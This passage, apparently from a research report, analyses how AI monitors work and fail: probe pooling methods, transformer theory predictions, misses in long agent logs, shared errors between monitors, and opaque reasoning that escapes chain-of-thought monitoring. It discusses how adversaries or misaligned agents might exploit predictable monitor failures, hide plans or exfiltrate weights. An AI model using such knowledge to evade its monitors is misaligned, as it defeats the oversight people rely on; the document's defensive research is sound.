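An activation probe uses vectors that the monitored model has already computed, so it doesn't have to process the transcript again. In the simplest design, the probe takes the dot product of the vector $x_j$ at each token with a learned vector $w$, which gives a score $s_j = w \cdot x_j$. It then combines, or pools, the scores of all $n$ tokens into one. The pooling method determines much of what the probe can detect.

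The simplest choice is the mean. If $m$ harmful tokens score $a$ and all the others score $b$, the mean is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j = b + \frac{m}{n}(a-b).$$

Suppose 100 harmful tokens score 19 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the mean score is above zero. In an input of 1,000 tokens, the mean is 1, so the probe raises an alarm. In an input of 900,000 tokens, the mean is −0.998, so it doesn't. With no harmful tokens, the mean would be −1, which is almost the same.

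A maximum doesn't shrink in this way, but it can't be used to count events. If every deletion gets the same score, the maximum is the same for one deletion as for twenty. False alarms also become more likely as harmless text accumulates. If one harmless token in ten million scores above the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is 0.01% for an input of 1,000 tokens and 9.5% for a million.

In principle, a sum over tokens can count deletions if each deletion adds 1 and every other token adds 0. But if the harmless tokens score 0.001 on average, 800,000 of them add 800 to the total. Subtracting that expected amount helps only partly, because random errors add up too. If the errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per token, the total would typically be off by about 90, so a count of 20 would be too small to distinguish from the error.

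These limits apply to the pooling step. The vector at each token may already include information the monitored model has drawn from earlier text. For example, Dai and Fan could read a count from the vector at a single token, at least for short rows of identical items. If an agent's model kept an internal count of its deletions, a probe with a maximum could detect that the total had passed 20. But an agent's task gives it little reason to keep such a count, and the probe can't use a total that the model never computed.

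The best pooling method depends on how the evidence is spread. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognize conversations, such as medical ones, in which bad advice could do serious harm. They compared six pooling methods, and the best were the mean and two kinds of weighted average, which all use every token. Probes based on a maximum came close on only one collection of medical dialogues, perhaps because a few specific words were enough there. McKenzie and colleagues explain that the stakes often become clear only from the whole conversation.

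Their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations at a false-alarm rate of 1%, against 55% for the best language model they tested.

### The Gemini probes at a million tokens

The ranking changes when a short harmful request sits in a very long input. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short inputs, then tested them on inputs that were often close to a million tokens long and mostly consisted of code. The table also includes their multi-turn attacks, which are conversations that start harmlessly and become openly malicious.

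| Monitor | Attacks missed in long inputs | Harmless long inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Probe, attention-weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Same kind of probe, maximum instead of average | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% |
| Probe, highest average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Probe, attention-weighted average, trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
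| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a prompt | 55.4% | 0.2% | 27.4% |

The first and third rows show the weaknesses expected from the arithmetic. Taking the mean misses nearly every attack because the surrounding code dilutes the signal, while taking the maximum catches every attack but also flags 44% of the harmless inputs. An attention probe learns to weight some tokens more than others, but after training on short inputs it misses 88% of the attacks in long ones.

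The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests computes a weighted average over each stretch of ten consecutive tokens and returns the highest average. Text outside the stretch can't dilute that average, and one stray token has less influence than it would in a plain maximum. On long inputs, the probe did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

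Training the attention probe on long inputs also solved the problem, so its architecture doesn't prevent it from finding a short request among a million tokens. But this made training 22 times as expensive. This probe, at least, failed mostly because its training inputs were too short.

However, the selected probe doesn't combine evidence from different stretches of a transcript, so it can't relate one passage to another unless the model's own vectors contain the connection. The multi-turn attacks give some indication of how much this matters. The probe missed 26% of them, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The plain maximum missed only 2.7%, but it flagged 70% of the harmless conversations about security.

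### A probe with a memory

A recurrent probe instead combines evidence by updating a stored state at every token. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026) describes such a probe for Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 adjustable weights and was trained on over a million labelled chunks of agent transcripts, where a chunk is a single request, action or explanation.

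At a setting meant to flag at most 5% of harmless transcripts, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks in the test set. Kimi K3, a language model that read the text, caught 72.7%. The comparison somewhat favours the probe because it was trained on labels made by the same procedure as the test labels, while Kimi K3 only had a prompt. Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe on separate cybersecurity requests without a long history when few false alarms were allowed.

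Most of the test transcripts weren't very long, with a median of about 19,000 tokens and a maximum of 221,000. When Alfano and colleagues grouped the chunks by how much text came before them, every method got worse at detection as the preceding text grew, though the recurrent probe performed best at every length. Only 29 transcripts had chunks with at least 128,000 tokens before them, so the result at that length is imprecise. Differences in content may explain some of the decline.

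The evidence about false alarms is better. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions of up to a million tokens. Three language models that judged whole sessions flagged at most 0.09%.

Whether such a probe could keep a total depends on how it updates its state. This one uses a design called minGRU, in which each number in the state changes according to

$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\,h_{t-1} + z_t\,c_t.$$

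Here $c_t$ is a new value and $z_t$, between 0 and 1, determines how far the state moves towards it. Both depend only on the current token's features. Suppose the state starts at 0, each deletion moves it 5% of the remaining distance to 1, and other tokens don't change it. The state is then 0.623 after 19 deletions and 0.642 after 20, so a threshold between them could answer the deletions question.

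But the other tokens must leave the state almost exactly unchanged. If each one moves it towards zero by one part in 100,000, only 0.03% of the effect of a deletion 800,000 tokens back remains.

The logging question is harder for this design. If all the switch commands look the same to the probe, each one applies the same update, and that update can't make the higher of two values end up below the other. The state therefore can't alternate between "on" and "off". A probe could still get the answer if the language model's vectors already contained it. Alfano and colleagues didn't test totals or switches, because they labeled each chunk by whether it was harmful, not by whether a quantity had passed a limit.

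### Harm that no single step contains

Almost none of this research tests harm that a monitor can recognize only by combining many parts of a transcript. Martin and Roger note that they only tested harm confined to a short part of the transcript, and that harm spread over the whole of it could be even harder to detect. StepShield marks one step as the start of the harm. The long inputs in the Gemini study contain a harmful request that would be recognizable without the surrounding code. Ghorbanpour and Fraser used many harmful items at once, but each was harmful by itself, and the models never had to give a verdict that depended on the total.

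The multi-turn attacks in the Gemini study come closest to an exception, since their purpose emerges gradually. But these conversations end up openly malicious, so a monitor may be able to catch them from the last turns alone. The labels in the recurrent probe's training data do depend on the earlier conversation, so a chunk can count as harmful because of what came before it. However, the results don't separate such chunks from those that are harmful on their own.

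*StepSafe* (2026) gives a practical reason for the shortage. Some violations consist of steps that look harmless individually but add up to a risk that a monitor can recognize only by looking back at earlier actions. The usual label for a whole transcript records only that something went wrong, not which earlier evidence justifies stepping in or when there was enough of it.

A better test could use pairs of long logs, modeled on the paired plans of Han and colleagues. The two logs could be identical except that one has 19 deletions and the other has 20, under a rule that allows at most 19. Or one log could show every credential being revoked and the other all but one. The monitor would first judge both logs under its normal instructions, then answer a direct question, such as how many deletions each log contains. Comparing its judgments with its answers would help distinguish a wrong count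 from a failure to apply the rule.

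## Can a monitor's failures be predicted?

Nobody seems to have run such paired logs yet, so the evidence for prediction comes from simpler tasks. A theory might predict which tasks models fail at, at what length they fail, or which models fail. The evidence differs a lot between these three kinds of prediction. Kolaitis and Sengupta end their survey by calling the link between formal results and the behaviour of trained models a central challenge for the field.

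### Which tasks: the BAPO experiments

Schnabel and colleagues tested BAPO on GPT, Claude and Gemini models that answered without written reasoning. Their main comparison used three tasks classed as easy under BAPO and three classed as hard, with 100 random instances of each task at each input length. Most tasks have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 50% on them. With 100 instances, a score near 50% could be off by about 10 points either way.

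Most models did well on the easy tasks at every length. On the hard ones, accuracy was low or fell quickly, and at a length of 200 no model beat guessing. Larger models did better than smaller ones, but their accuracy also fell.

Two further experiments used more realistic material. Models were much better at finding the one negative hotel review in a set than at deciding whether most reviews were positive. They also did poorly when they had to follow two chains of variable assignments in code and report whether the last variable held "a" or "b".

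About 250 words of written reasoning helped modestly, mainly on short inputs. But o3, which had no limit on its reasoning length, did extremely well on the hard tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did nearly as well. They often wrote thousands of tokens, sometimes over 10,000. The failures BAPO predicts are therefore a concern for monitors that answer immediately or reason only briefly.

These models date from 2024 and 2025. Tomlinson and colleagues later found that GPT-5.2 without reasoning also fell to chance on three hard problems. Since all three were hard, that result can't show whether BAPO still separates hard tasks from easy ones.

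### Seven theories and a simple rule

Two of BAPO's creators have since helped run a much broader test. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) worked out what seven theories predict for 19 tasks. They then trained small transformers on the tasks and tested five pretrained language models on 17 of those tasks, with reasoning off. They counted a task as easy for language models if at least one of the five scored 90% at the largest input size, 128, after a correction for guessing, which means getting 95% right on yes-or-no questions.

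The table shows how many outcomes each of four theories predicted correctly. For comparison, the last row gives the score of a rule that labels every task hard.

| | Small networks, trained and tested at the same length (19 tasks) | Small networks, tested on longer inputs (16 tasks) | Language models (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| BAPO | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| AC0 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
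| TC0 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| "Everything is hard" | 11 | 10 | 15 |

C-RASP clearly beats the simple rule for small networks, but no theory beats the simple rule for language models. The language models passed only two tasks: checking whether all or any items in a list have a given value, and checking whether a list of links contains a particular link.

The language models failed all six tasks classified as hard under BAPO. But they failed 15 of the 17 tasks overall, so six tasks picked at random would all have been failures about 40% of the time. The models passed only two of the 11 tasks classified as easy. They even failed to look up the item at a given position, which models had done well in the 2025 experiments. The strict pass mark may explain part of that difference.

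With reasoning off, the language models failed both parity and majority at size 128. C-RASP predicted only the parity failure, and BAPO only the majority failure. A monitor that answers in a single pass could therefore get both the logging question and the majority question wrong. With reasoning on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to size 128, but not binary addition.

C-RASP can also underestimate what transformers can do, because it can't look things up by their content. Altabaa and colleagues prove that for some lookup tasks, a C-RASP program must have size at least about $2^m/m$, while a single attention head needs only width proportional to $m$. For $m = 20$, the program size is at least about 52,000. A "no program" result is therefore weak evidence that a monitor will fail when it has to match many names.

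OpenAI has replaced both GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and newer models may pass more of these tasks. On current evidence, an operator has good reason to test a monitor on any question that a theory predicts will be hard, but should also test it on the questions predicted to be easy.

### At what length

Neither BAPO nor C-RASP gives the length at which a particular model fails, but one author does claim to compute such a limit in advance. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis, argues that reasoning breaks down after a number of steps that depends only on the model's shape:

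$$d^* \approx 2.74\,\ln L\,\sqrt{\ln d},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $d$ the length of the vectors. Guo fitted the constant to 12 older open models on addition, logical proofs and navigation in a grid, where the measured limits were between 19 and 30 steps.

The formula doesn't fit newer results. Even for a model with 200 layers and vectors of 50,000 numbers, it gives only 48 steps, yet GPT-5.6 Terra, with written reasoning, reliably tracked a four-state machine through 320. Changing the symbols can also cut a model's counting capacity severalfold, even though the model's shape stays the same. Guo acknowledges that another bound in the thesis, on planning, is about 50 times too high. It allows 89 steps where the models managed fewer than two.

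For now, researchers have to measure the limits, and the measurements are quite stable. When Dai and Fan rescanned the region around the counting limit five times in each of nine models, the standard deviation ranged from 0.7% to 6% of each model's capacity.

A counting limit measured on its own may not hold when a monitor has other work to do. Dai and Fan had two models count while carrying out a second task. Claude Sonnet 5's counting capacity fell to 67% of its usual value when it also had to follow a chain of pointers. Gemini 3.7 Flash's fell to 81% when it also had to apply a rule to a grid, though unrelated text of the same length may cause much of that drop. Most other combinations of model and second task had little effect.

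How high a model can count also depends on the form of the input. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), a study of counting in images, Gemini 3.7 Flash counted up to 150 dots with 80% accuracy. Its capacity for letters in text was 352, but that figure uses a looser threshold, the count at which accuracy falls below 50%. Operators therefore need to measure a monitor's limits on records that look like their own logs.

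### In which model

A model's size only roughly predicts whether it will fail. Across 103 models whose sizes are public, the correlation between parameter count and counting capacity was 0.69. But capacity can drop sharply from one version to the next, as it did between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8.

A model's performance on one task doesn't reliably predict its performance on another. Dai and Fan measured how many object swaps a model could follow with reasoning off. Across 22 models, the correlation between this number and counting capacity was 0.66, but it fell to 0.31 without the five Anthropic models. Much of the relationship may therefore reflect differences between developers.

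Activation probes have the same problem. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained probes to detect tokens that a model predicts badly, then controlled for the model's own confidence. The remaining correlation between the probe's output and the model's error was 0.313 in Mistral 7B but 0.093 in Llama 3.1 8B, although both models have 32 layers, 32 attention heads per layer and activation vectors of 4,096 numbers.

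Among models with the same training recipe, scores depended on the model's shape. In the Pythia family, three models with 24 layers and 16 heads per layer scored about 0.10, while six models with other shapes scored between 0.21 and 0.38. In one of the low-scoring models, the signal was strong early in training and mostly disappeared later. Carmichael's probes were meant to detect prediction errors, not harmful actions, but the results suggest that developers should test a probe on the finished model it will monitor.

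### Expressivity or capacity?

Unlike an expressivity limit, a capacity limit is specific to one trained model, and another model with the same architecture may have a much higher limit. Counting limits differ between models by up to a factor of 100, which suggests that they are capacity limits.

BAPO's theorems prove that some tasks are impossible under the assumption of a small, fixed bandwidth. Because of that assumption, a correct prediction from BAPO supports a hypothesis about trained models rather than a claim about what the architecture can express.

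A theory can also predict a failure correctly for the wrong reason. Altabaa and colleagues trained small networks with four layers, which is enough to compute parity. On eight-bit inputs, the networks got at most 59% of their training examples right, even though they could have memorized the answers for all 256 possible inputs. Several theories of expressivity had predicted this failure, but Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was training.

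The result depends on how the networks were trained. Liu and colleagues got networks to learn parity on 100-bit strings by requiring an answer after every bit. Altabaa and colleagues saw a similar effect on another of their tasks, checking for a link in a list. Their networks failed with feedback only on the final answer, but could learn the task with feedback on every link.

Sometimes a model has the right answer internally and still gives a wrong one. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) examined five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. A simple probe could read the correct number of repeated words almost perfectly at every layer. But a feed-forward block about nine-tenths of the way through the network overwrote the count with a fixed wrong answer. This happened with repeated words separated by spaces but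 not with repeated digits. Limited expressivity can't explain this error, because the model had already computed the count.

### Misses that a short program would catch

The strongest rival account puts many misses down to monitors not checking the right thing. *The Oversight Gap*, published in September 2026, begins with a bound on any monitor that reads a single transcript. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of transcripts from harmless runs and $P_1$ the distribution from harmful ones. The total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}$, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P_0$ and $P_1$ assign to the same set of transcripts. Balanced accuracy, $\mathrm{BA}$, is the average of the share of harmful transcripts that the monitor flags and the share of harmless ones that it clears. Then

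$$\mathrm{BA} \le \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1).$$

If the monitor flags a set $F$ of transcripts, its balanced accuracy is $\frac12 + \frac12\big(P_1(F) - P_0(F)\big)$, and by definition that difference can't exceed $\mathrm{TV}$.

For example, suppose an error message appears in 60% of harmful transcripts and 30% of harmless ones, and nothing else distinguishes them. The distance is 0.3, so the bound is 65%, and a bigger model or longer reasoning can't raise it. A monitor reaches the bound by flagging every transcript with the message, which catches 60% of the harmful ones and clears 70% of the harmless ones.

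A monitor may also lack background knowledge that it would need to use the evidence. Let $\mathrm{TV}_H$ be the largest difference in probability over only those sets that a monitor with a given body of knowledge could pick out. The total error then splits into three parts:

$$1 - \mathrm{BA} = \underbrace{\tfrac12(1 - \mathrm{TV})}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12(\mathrm{TV} - \mathrm{TV}_H)}_{\text{knowledge}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12(1 + \mathrm{TV}_H) - \mathrm{BA}}_{\text{utilisation}}.$$

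If $\mathrm{TV}$ is 0.9, $\mathrm{TV}_H$ is 0.7 and the monitor is 60% accurate, its 40 points of error consist of 5 from missing evidence, 10 from missing knowledge and 25 from failing to use the evidence and knowledge it has. The proof works for any class of monitors. If we choose the class of functions that a transformer can compute in one pass, the middle term measures the architecture's limit instead of missing knowledge.

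The experiments involved a service that stores personal details for several customers. A user asks for one detail, and the monitor must block the reply if the detail in it comes from someone else's record. In the easiest version, every leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. The distance was then 1, and a 20-line program that checked each value against a list of valid ones scored 100%. Nine language models averaged 60.9%, and the best scored 70%.

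In the easy version, adding an instruction to check whether the value was the right kind for the field raised the average score of seven of the models from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the gap to 100%. The remaining 16 points of error are unexplained. When leaked values were indistinguishable from genuine ones, the same instruction left the models at chance, as the bound requires.

The models' architecture did not cause the misses that the instruction corrected, because the weights stayed the same. Diluted attention and limited bandwidth can't have caused those misses either, because the transcripts were only two lines long. But such short transcripts make the experiment a poor guide to misses in very long logs. In Martin and Roger's study, monitors did worse on long transcripts than on short ones under the same instructions, so a missing instruction can't be the whole explanation.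 The nine models in the two-line experiment were also mostly older ones, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and had to answer within 40 tokens.

To detect leaks that are invisible in one transcript, the monitor needs a second run of the same request with the other customers' data changed. With both runs, the models averaged 65.8%. Instructing them to block the reply if the stated values differed between runs raised this to 90.0%. When they had to imagine the second run, they stayed at chance.

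Longer sessions hurt some monitors even when they had both runs and the rule. As sessions grew from 2 to 64 turns, two of the seven monitors, Mistral Small 24B and Qwen 2.5 72B, lost up to 39 points, while the other five stayed level or improved by up to 9. The short-session results didn't indicate which two would fail on long ones. The other five are also transformers, so a general limit of the architecture can't explain these failures.

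### A test to separate the explanations

A single experiment could compare all these accounts by asking the monitor the six questions about lists of numbered, already labelled actions. The lists could have 25, 100, 400, 1,600 and 6,400 actions, and each would be paired with a nearly identical list that requires a different answer. The monitor would be tested with reasoning off and with reasoning on. In each mode, it would judge every list once with a long set of rules that includes the relevant one and once with only the direct question.

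The test would include a short program that answers from the same text the monitor reads, to rule out missing evidence as the cause of a failure. Mechanical checks of the test itself are also important. In the first version of the benchmark for *The Oversight Gap*, the leaked value was larger or later than the genuine one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so comparing the two values was usually enough to identify the leak. The benchmark had this flaw even though two frontier models had approved all 40 categories of personal detail.

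With 400 lists for each combination, scores would be accurate to about 5 points. That makes 48,000 verdicts per model. The explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | Reasoning off, as lists get longer | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | Only copying must eventually fail, if L ≠ NL | Copying recovers |
| C-RASP | Logging fails beyond the training length, as does copying with overwritten files; password, deletions and majority hold up | Logging recovers |
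| BAPO | Majority, credential and copying fail; password, logging and deletions hold up | All recover if the reasoning is long enough |
| Diluted attention | All six get worse, even password, especially among similar actions | Helps if the model works through the list in small parts |
| Counting capacity | Deletions and majority fail once the counts exceed the model's limit | Recovery is likely because the actions have numbers |
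| Unused ability | Scores are low at every length with the set of rules and much higher with the direct question | The difference shrinks if reasoning leads the model to the right check |

Since language models failed both parity and majority at size 128, the test should record the length at which the monitor starts to fail each of the logging and majority questions. Failing the logging question first would favour C-RASP, and failing the majority question first would favour BAPO. If the monitor starts to fail those two and the password question at about the same length, diluted attention is the more likely cause.

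The C-RASP prediction also depends on the input lengths a model was trained on, which developers of commercial models rarely publish. The test should therefore include an open model fine-tuned on lists of up to 100 actions. If that model still answers the logging question accurately on lists of 6,400 actions with reasoning off, the C-RASP prediction is wrong in the case where it should be most accurate.

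## Could an adversary exploit a predictable failure?

Even a rough prediction of a monitor's failures could help an adversary hide harm. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) consider both human attackers and misaligned agents, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. They suggest that most of the risk may come from adversaries who try to evade monitoring. If so, tests of monitors may need to include a red team, a group that plays the attacker.

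### Misses without an adversary

Long stretches of ordinary work can also cause a monitor to miss harm, even without an adversary. In Martin and Roger's study, harmless coding activity alone made models miss harmful episodes much more often. A monitor could likewise miss an agent accidentally deleting the wrong backup during a long night's work.

Accidents and adversaries require different measurements. For accidents, the relevant measure is the monitor's average miss rate on typical transcripts. If one session in 10,000 contains a harmful accident and the monitor misses 20% of these, one session in 50,000 contains an undetected harmful accident. That average is of little use for predicting how often an adversary will evade the monitor, because the adversary's transcripts may not be typical. A proof that some pair of logs must confuse a monitor also reveals little about the risk of accidents,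 because ordinary work may never produce either log.

### Four steps from a theorem to a weakness

A theorem about transformers gives an adversary a usable weakness only if four things are true.

An exploit first requires two transcripts, one harmful and one harmless, that the monitor cannot tell apart. The impossibility proofs address this requirement, but they cover idealised machines. BAPO's proofs assume a small, fixed bandwidth, and the bound by Chen, Peng and Wu guarantees failure only on inputs far longer than any real log.

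The adversary must also find such transcripts without free access to the monitor. The proofs are little help, because they typically show that two such inputs exist without identifying them. A real monitor's trained weights determine which transcripts it confuses. An offline monitor normally gives the agent no verdict to learn from. The agent does learn something whenever a live monitor blocks an action, but a stopping rule like Claude Code's limits trial and error.

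To exploit the failure, an adversary also needs the actions in the confusing transcript to cause harm. The proofs use strings of marks or tables of lookups as inputs, but a transcript records commands that must work on a real system. A monitor that can't tell 990 flagged actions from 1,020 has a dangerous weakness only if some real harm depends on that difference.

Finally, the harm must get past every other check, which may include human reviewers, access permissions and ordinary programs. A program that counts deletions, for example, doesn't have a transformer's difficulty with counting.

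A list of conditions that must all be met can make a risk look smaller than it is. An adversary doesn't have to start from a theorem, and the drop in detection on long transcripts is a weakness whether or not any theory explains it. But the list shows that the theorems alone would give an adversary little help. Public theory is also a poor guide to real monitors so far, since no theory that Altabaa and colleagues tested predicted language models' failures better than a trivial rule.

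### When two monitors miss the same thing

There is more reason for concern when several monitors share a weakness, because a second monitor adds little protection if it misses the same transcripts as the first. Nearly all monitors are transformers, and anyone can study transformers through published proofs and open models.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. They study pairs of models that judge whether fixed claims are true, and call it false agreement when both accept a false one. For monitors, the equivalent is that both clear a harmful transcript. If the two miss rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, the rate of shared misses is

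$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful transcripts and their errors are independent, 1% of harmful transcripts will get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 4.2% will. In the worst case, the monitors miss exactly the same transcripts, and 10% get past both.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families on five datasets. With one kind of activation probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. However, false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe, false agreement was slightly higher across families than within them. In the example of two monitors with 10% miss rates, the same drop in correlation would lower shared misses from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving one monitor's miss rate at the original correlation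 would lower them more, to 2.9%.

Probes that read the models' internal states instead of their answers reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' answers.

Shared misses are also hard to notice, because neither monitor raises an alarm. Gorbett and colleagues show that contradictions can reveal some of them without anyone knowing the right answers. Suppose two monitors judge the statements "the agent made at least 20 deletions" and "the agent made fewer than 20". If both monitors accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false statement, there is no contradiction to reveal the error. In the experiments, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the models' shared errors, depending on the dataset, after a correction for the models' tendency to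 answer yes.

Other studies also find correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the correlation is substantially higher among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper gives as typical for human forecasters. These figures aren't comparable with those of Gorbett and colleagues, because forecasting errors vary in size and verdicts are only right or wrong.

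It is less clear that the transformer architecture causes the correlation. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. Its preliminary analysis suggests that switching architectures, for example to the recurrent design Mamba, may not be enough to make errors more diverse. Similar training data could explain the shared errors. That would weaken the link to the theorems, but adding a monitor of a different design still might not fix the problem.

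Some of the measured limits also vary too much between models to produce identical failures. For example, two transformers may start miscounting at very different lengths, and long sessions hurt only some of the monitors in *The Oversight Gap*.

Errors shared by the monitor and the agent could matter even without an adversary. If the agent wrongly concludes that the user authorized a deletion, a monitor from the same model family may draw the same wrong conclusion from the same text. Gorbett and colleagues tested models judging fixed claims, and they note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output.

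### The agent has limits too

A misaligned agent is usually a transformer as well. To carry out a long plan, it has to keep track of what it has done, what remains and what the monitor might notice. Korbak and colleagues argue that a transformer can't do enough of this without writing out its reasoning.

They argue that the most severe harms, such as sabotage or an agent copying its own weights out of the company, probably require sophisticated planning. Planning requires working memory to store intermediate results and use them in further reasoning. In a transformer, information moves from earlier layers to later ones and can return to the first layer only as a written token. Any sufficiently long chain of serial steps therefore has to pass through the written reasoning. Models also learn from human text to use words roughly as people do, so a human or another model can usually understand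 what they write.

If the argument holds, the monitor's job is easier because it may only have to find the sentence that states a plan, rather than infer the plan from 2,000 actions. That task is more like the password question than one that requires aggregation, although monitors can miss even obvious harm in long transcripts. The monitor must also receive the reasoning, which Anthropic deliberately withholds from its live monitor for Claude Code.

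A model may write down its reasoning because it has to, or only because it tends to. Monitors benefit when a model states a harmful intention that it could have acted on without stating, but a future model could drop this habit. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the past success of monitoring written reasoning came from necessity and how much from habit.

Even necessary reasoning comes with conditions:

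- The text must be readable. A model could in principle give words meanings that nobody else can decode.
- The harmful part must be in it. A model might write down only the innocent part of its reasoning and do the rest internally.
- The harm must need long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms do, especially as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes tasks.
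- The architecture must not gain another route for long serial reasoning.

The argument also doesn't apply to a human attacker, who can plan elsewhere and give the agent only short, simple steps. It concerns the number of serial steps, whereas dilution and limited bandwidth affect how well a monitor combines facts from a long text. The agent and the monitor could therefore reach their limits at quite different points, even if they are the same model.

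### How much can happen between two words?

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the argument into a measurable quantity. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do between points that people can interpret, such as written tokens. They represent the model as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and count the operations on the longest path. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the result is at most

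$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T,$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. At the model's maximum input length this comes to 11,662, and doubling the length adds only 20.

This is an upper bound, and it doesn't show that a 2,000-step plan has to be written out. A single useful step may take many of these small operations, since just adding $D$ numbers takes about $\log_2 D$ of them in sequence. Low-depth circuits also can't solve planning under uncertainty if widely believed conjectures are true, but that result, like those about TC0, applies to inputs that grow without limit.

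The bound is more useful for comparing designs. With $L$ layers, vectors of $D$ numbers and $R$ reasoning steps, Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that the opaque depth grows at most like this:

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in words | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Recurrent layers in place of attention | $(L + T)\log D$ |
| Transformer that passes its reasoning on as vectors | $L R(\log T + \log D)$ |
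| Lasting memory that people can't read | No limit in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

If Gemma 3 27B took 1,000 reasoning steps as vectors instead of words, the bound would rise from about 12,000 to about 12 million.

This became a practical concern in September 2026. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, Kahn (2026) reported that part of OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth, a design that runs some layers repeatedly, so some of its reasoning is not in words. OpenAI said it had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

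In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". They found that depth has grown slowly in open-weight models and would probably keep growing slowly if developers kept enlarging standard transformers. Designs that carry vectors from one token to the next could increase it far more.

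Training can also teach models to do more silent reasoning with the same architecture, by making better use of the depth they have. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their base model predicts text more accurately. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence. Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026) gives this as one reason OpenAI's ability to rely on written reasoning is "progressively diminishing".

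Another reason is that models are getting better at controlling their written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models had too little of this control for it to be a major risk, and that they had even less when they had to reason for longer. By November, it had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. It now expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor et al.), which draws on 25 expert interviews, likewise concludes that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode without effective intervention.

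### Untested links

Red teams test monitors, but there seems to be no published test of whether knowing a theoretical limit gives an adversary any advantage over trial and error. The evidence on shared errors comes from short claims and forecasting questions, so the correlation between two monitors' misses on long transcripts is unknown. The correlation could be higher for harm spread over many steps, which few monitor tests include. Researchers could measure it by giving several monitors the same long transcripts and comparing the rate of shared misses with the rate expected if their errors were independent.

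To test the argument about the agent's own limits, researchers would instead need to measure the longest harmful task a model can complete without writing anything incriminating. Tests of reasoning without written steps cover part of this, but mostly use problems with a single answer. An agent writes constantly as it works, in commands, file names and notes. It is unclear how much of a plan it could keep in that text without a reader recognizing it.

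## What would repair the failures?

The theory suggests the same simple repair whether a miss is accidental or caused by an adversary. A model could label each action separately, and a short program could add up the labels, since ordinary programs don't share transformers' difficulty with combining many facts.

### A total computed by a program

Suppose a company worries about agents that open many customer records without a reason. A model judges each of the 2,000 actions in the overnight log. It wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions and catches 80% of bad ones, and its errors are independent.

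A log with nothing wrong then gets $2{,}000 \times 0.01 = 20$ flags on average, with a standard deviation of 4.4. A log with 30 bad actions gets

$$30 \times 0.8 + 1{,}970 \times 0.01 = 43.7$$

on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9. If the program raises an alarm at 33 flags, the false-alarm rate is

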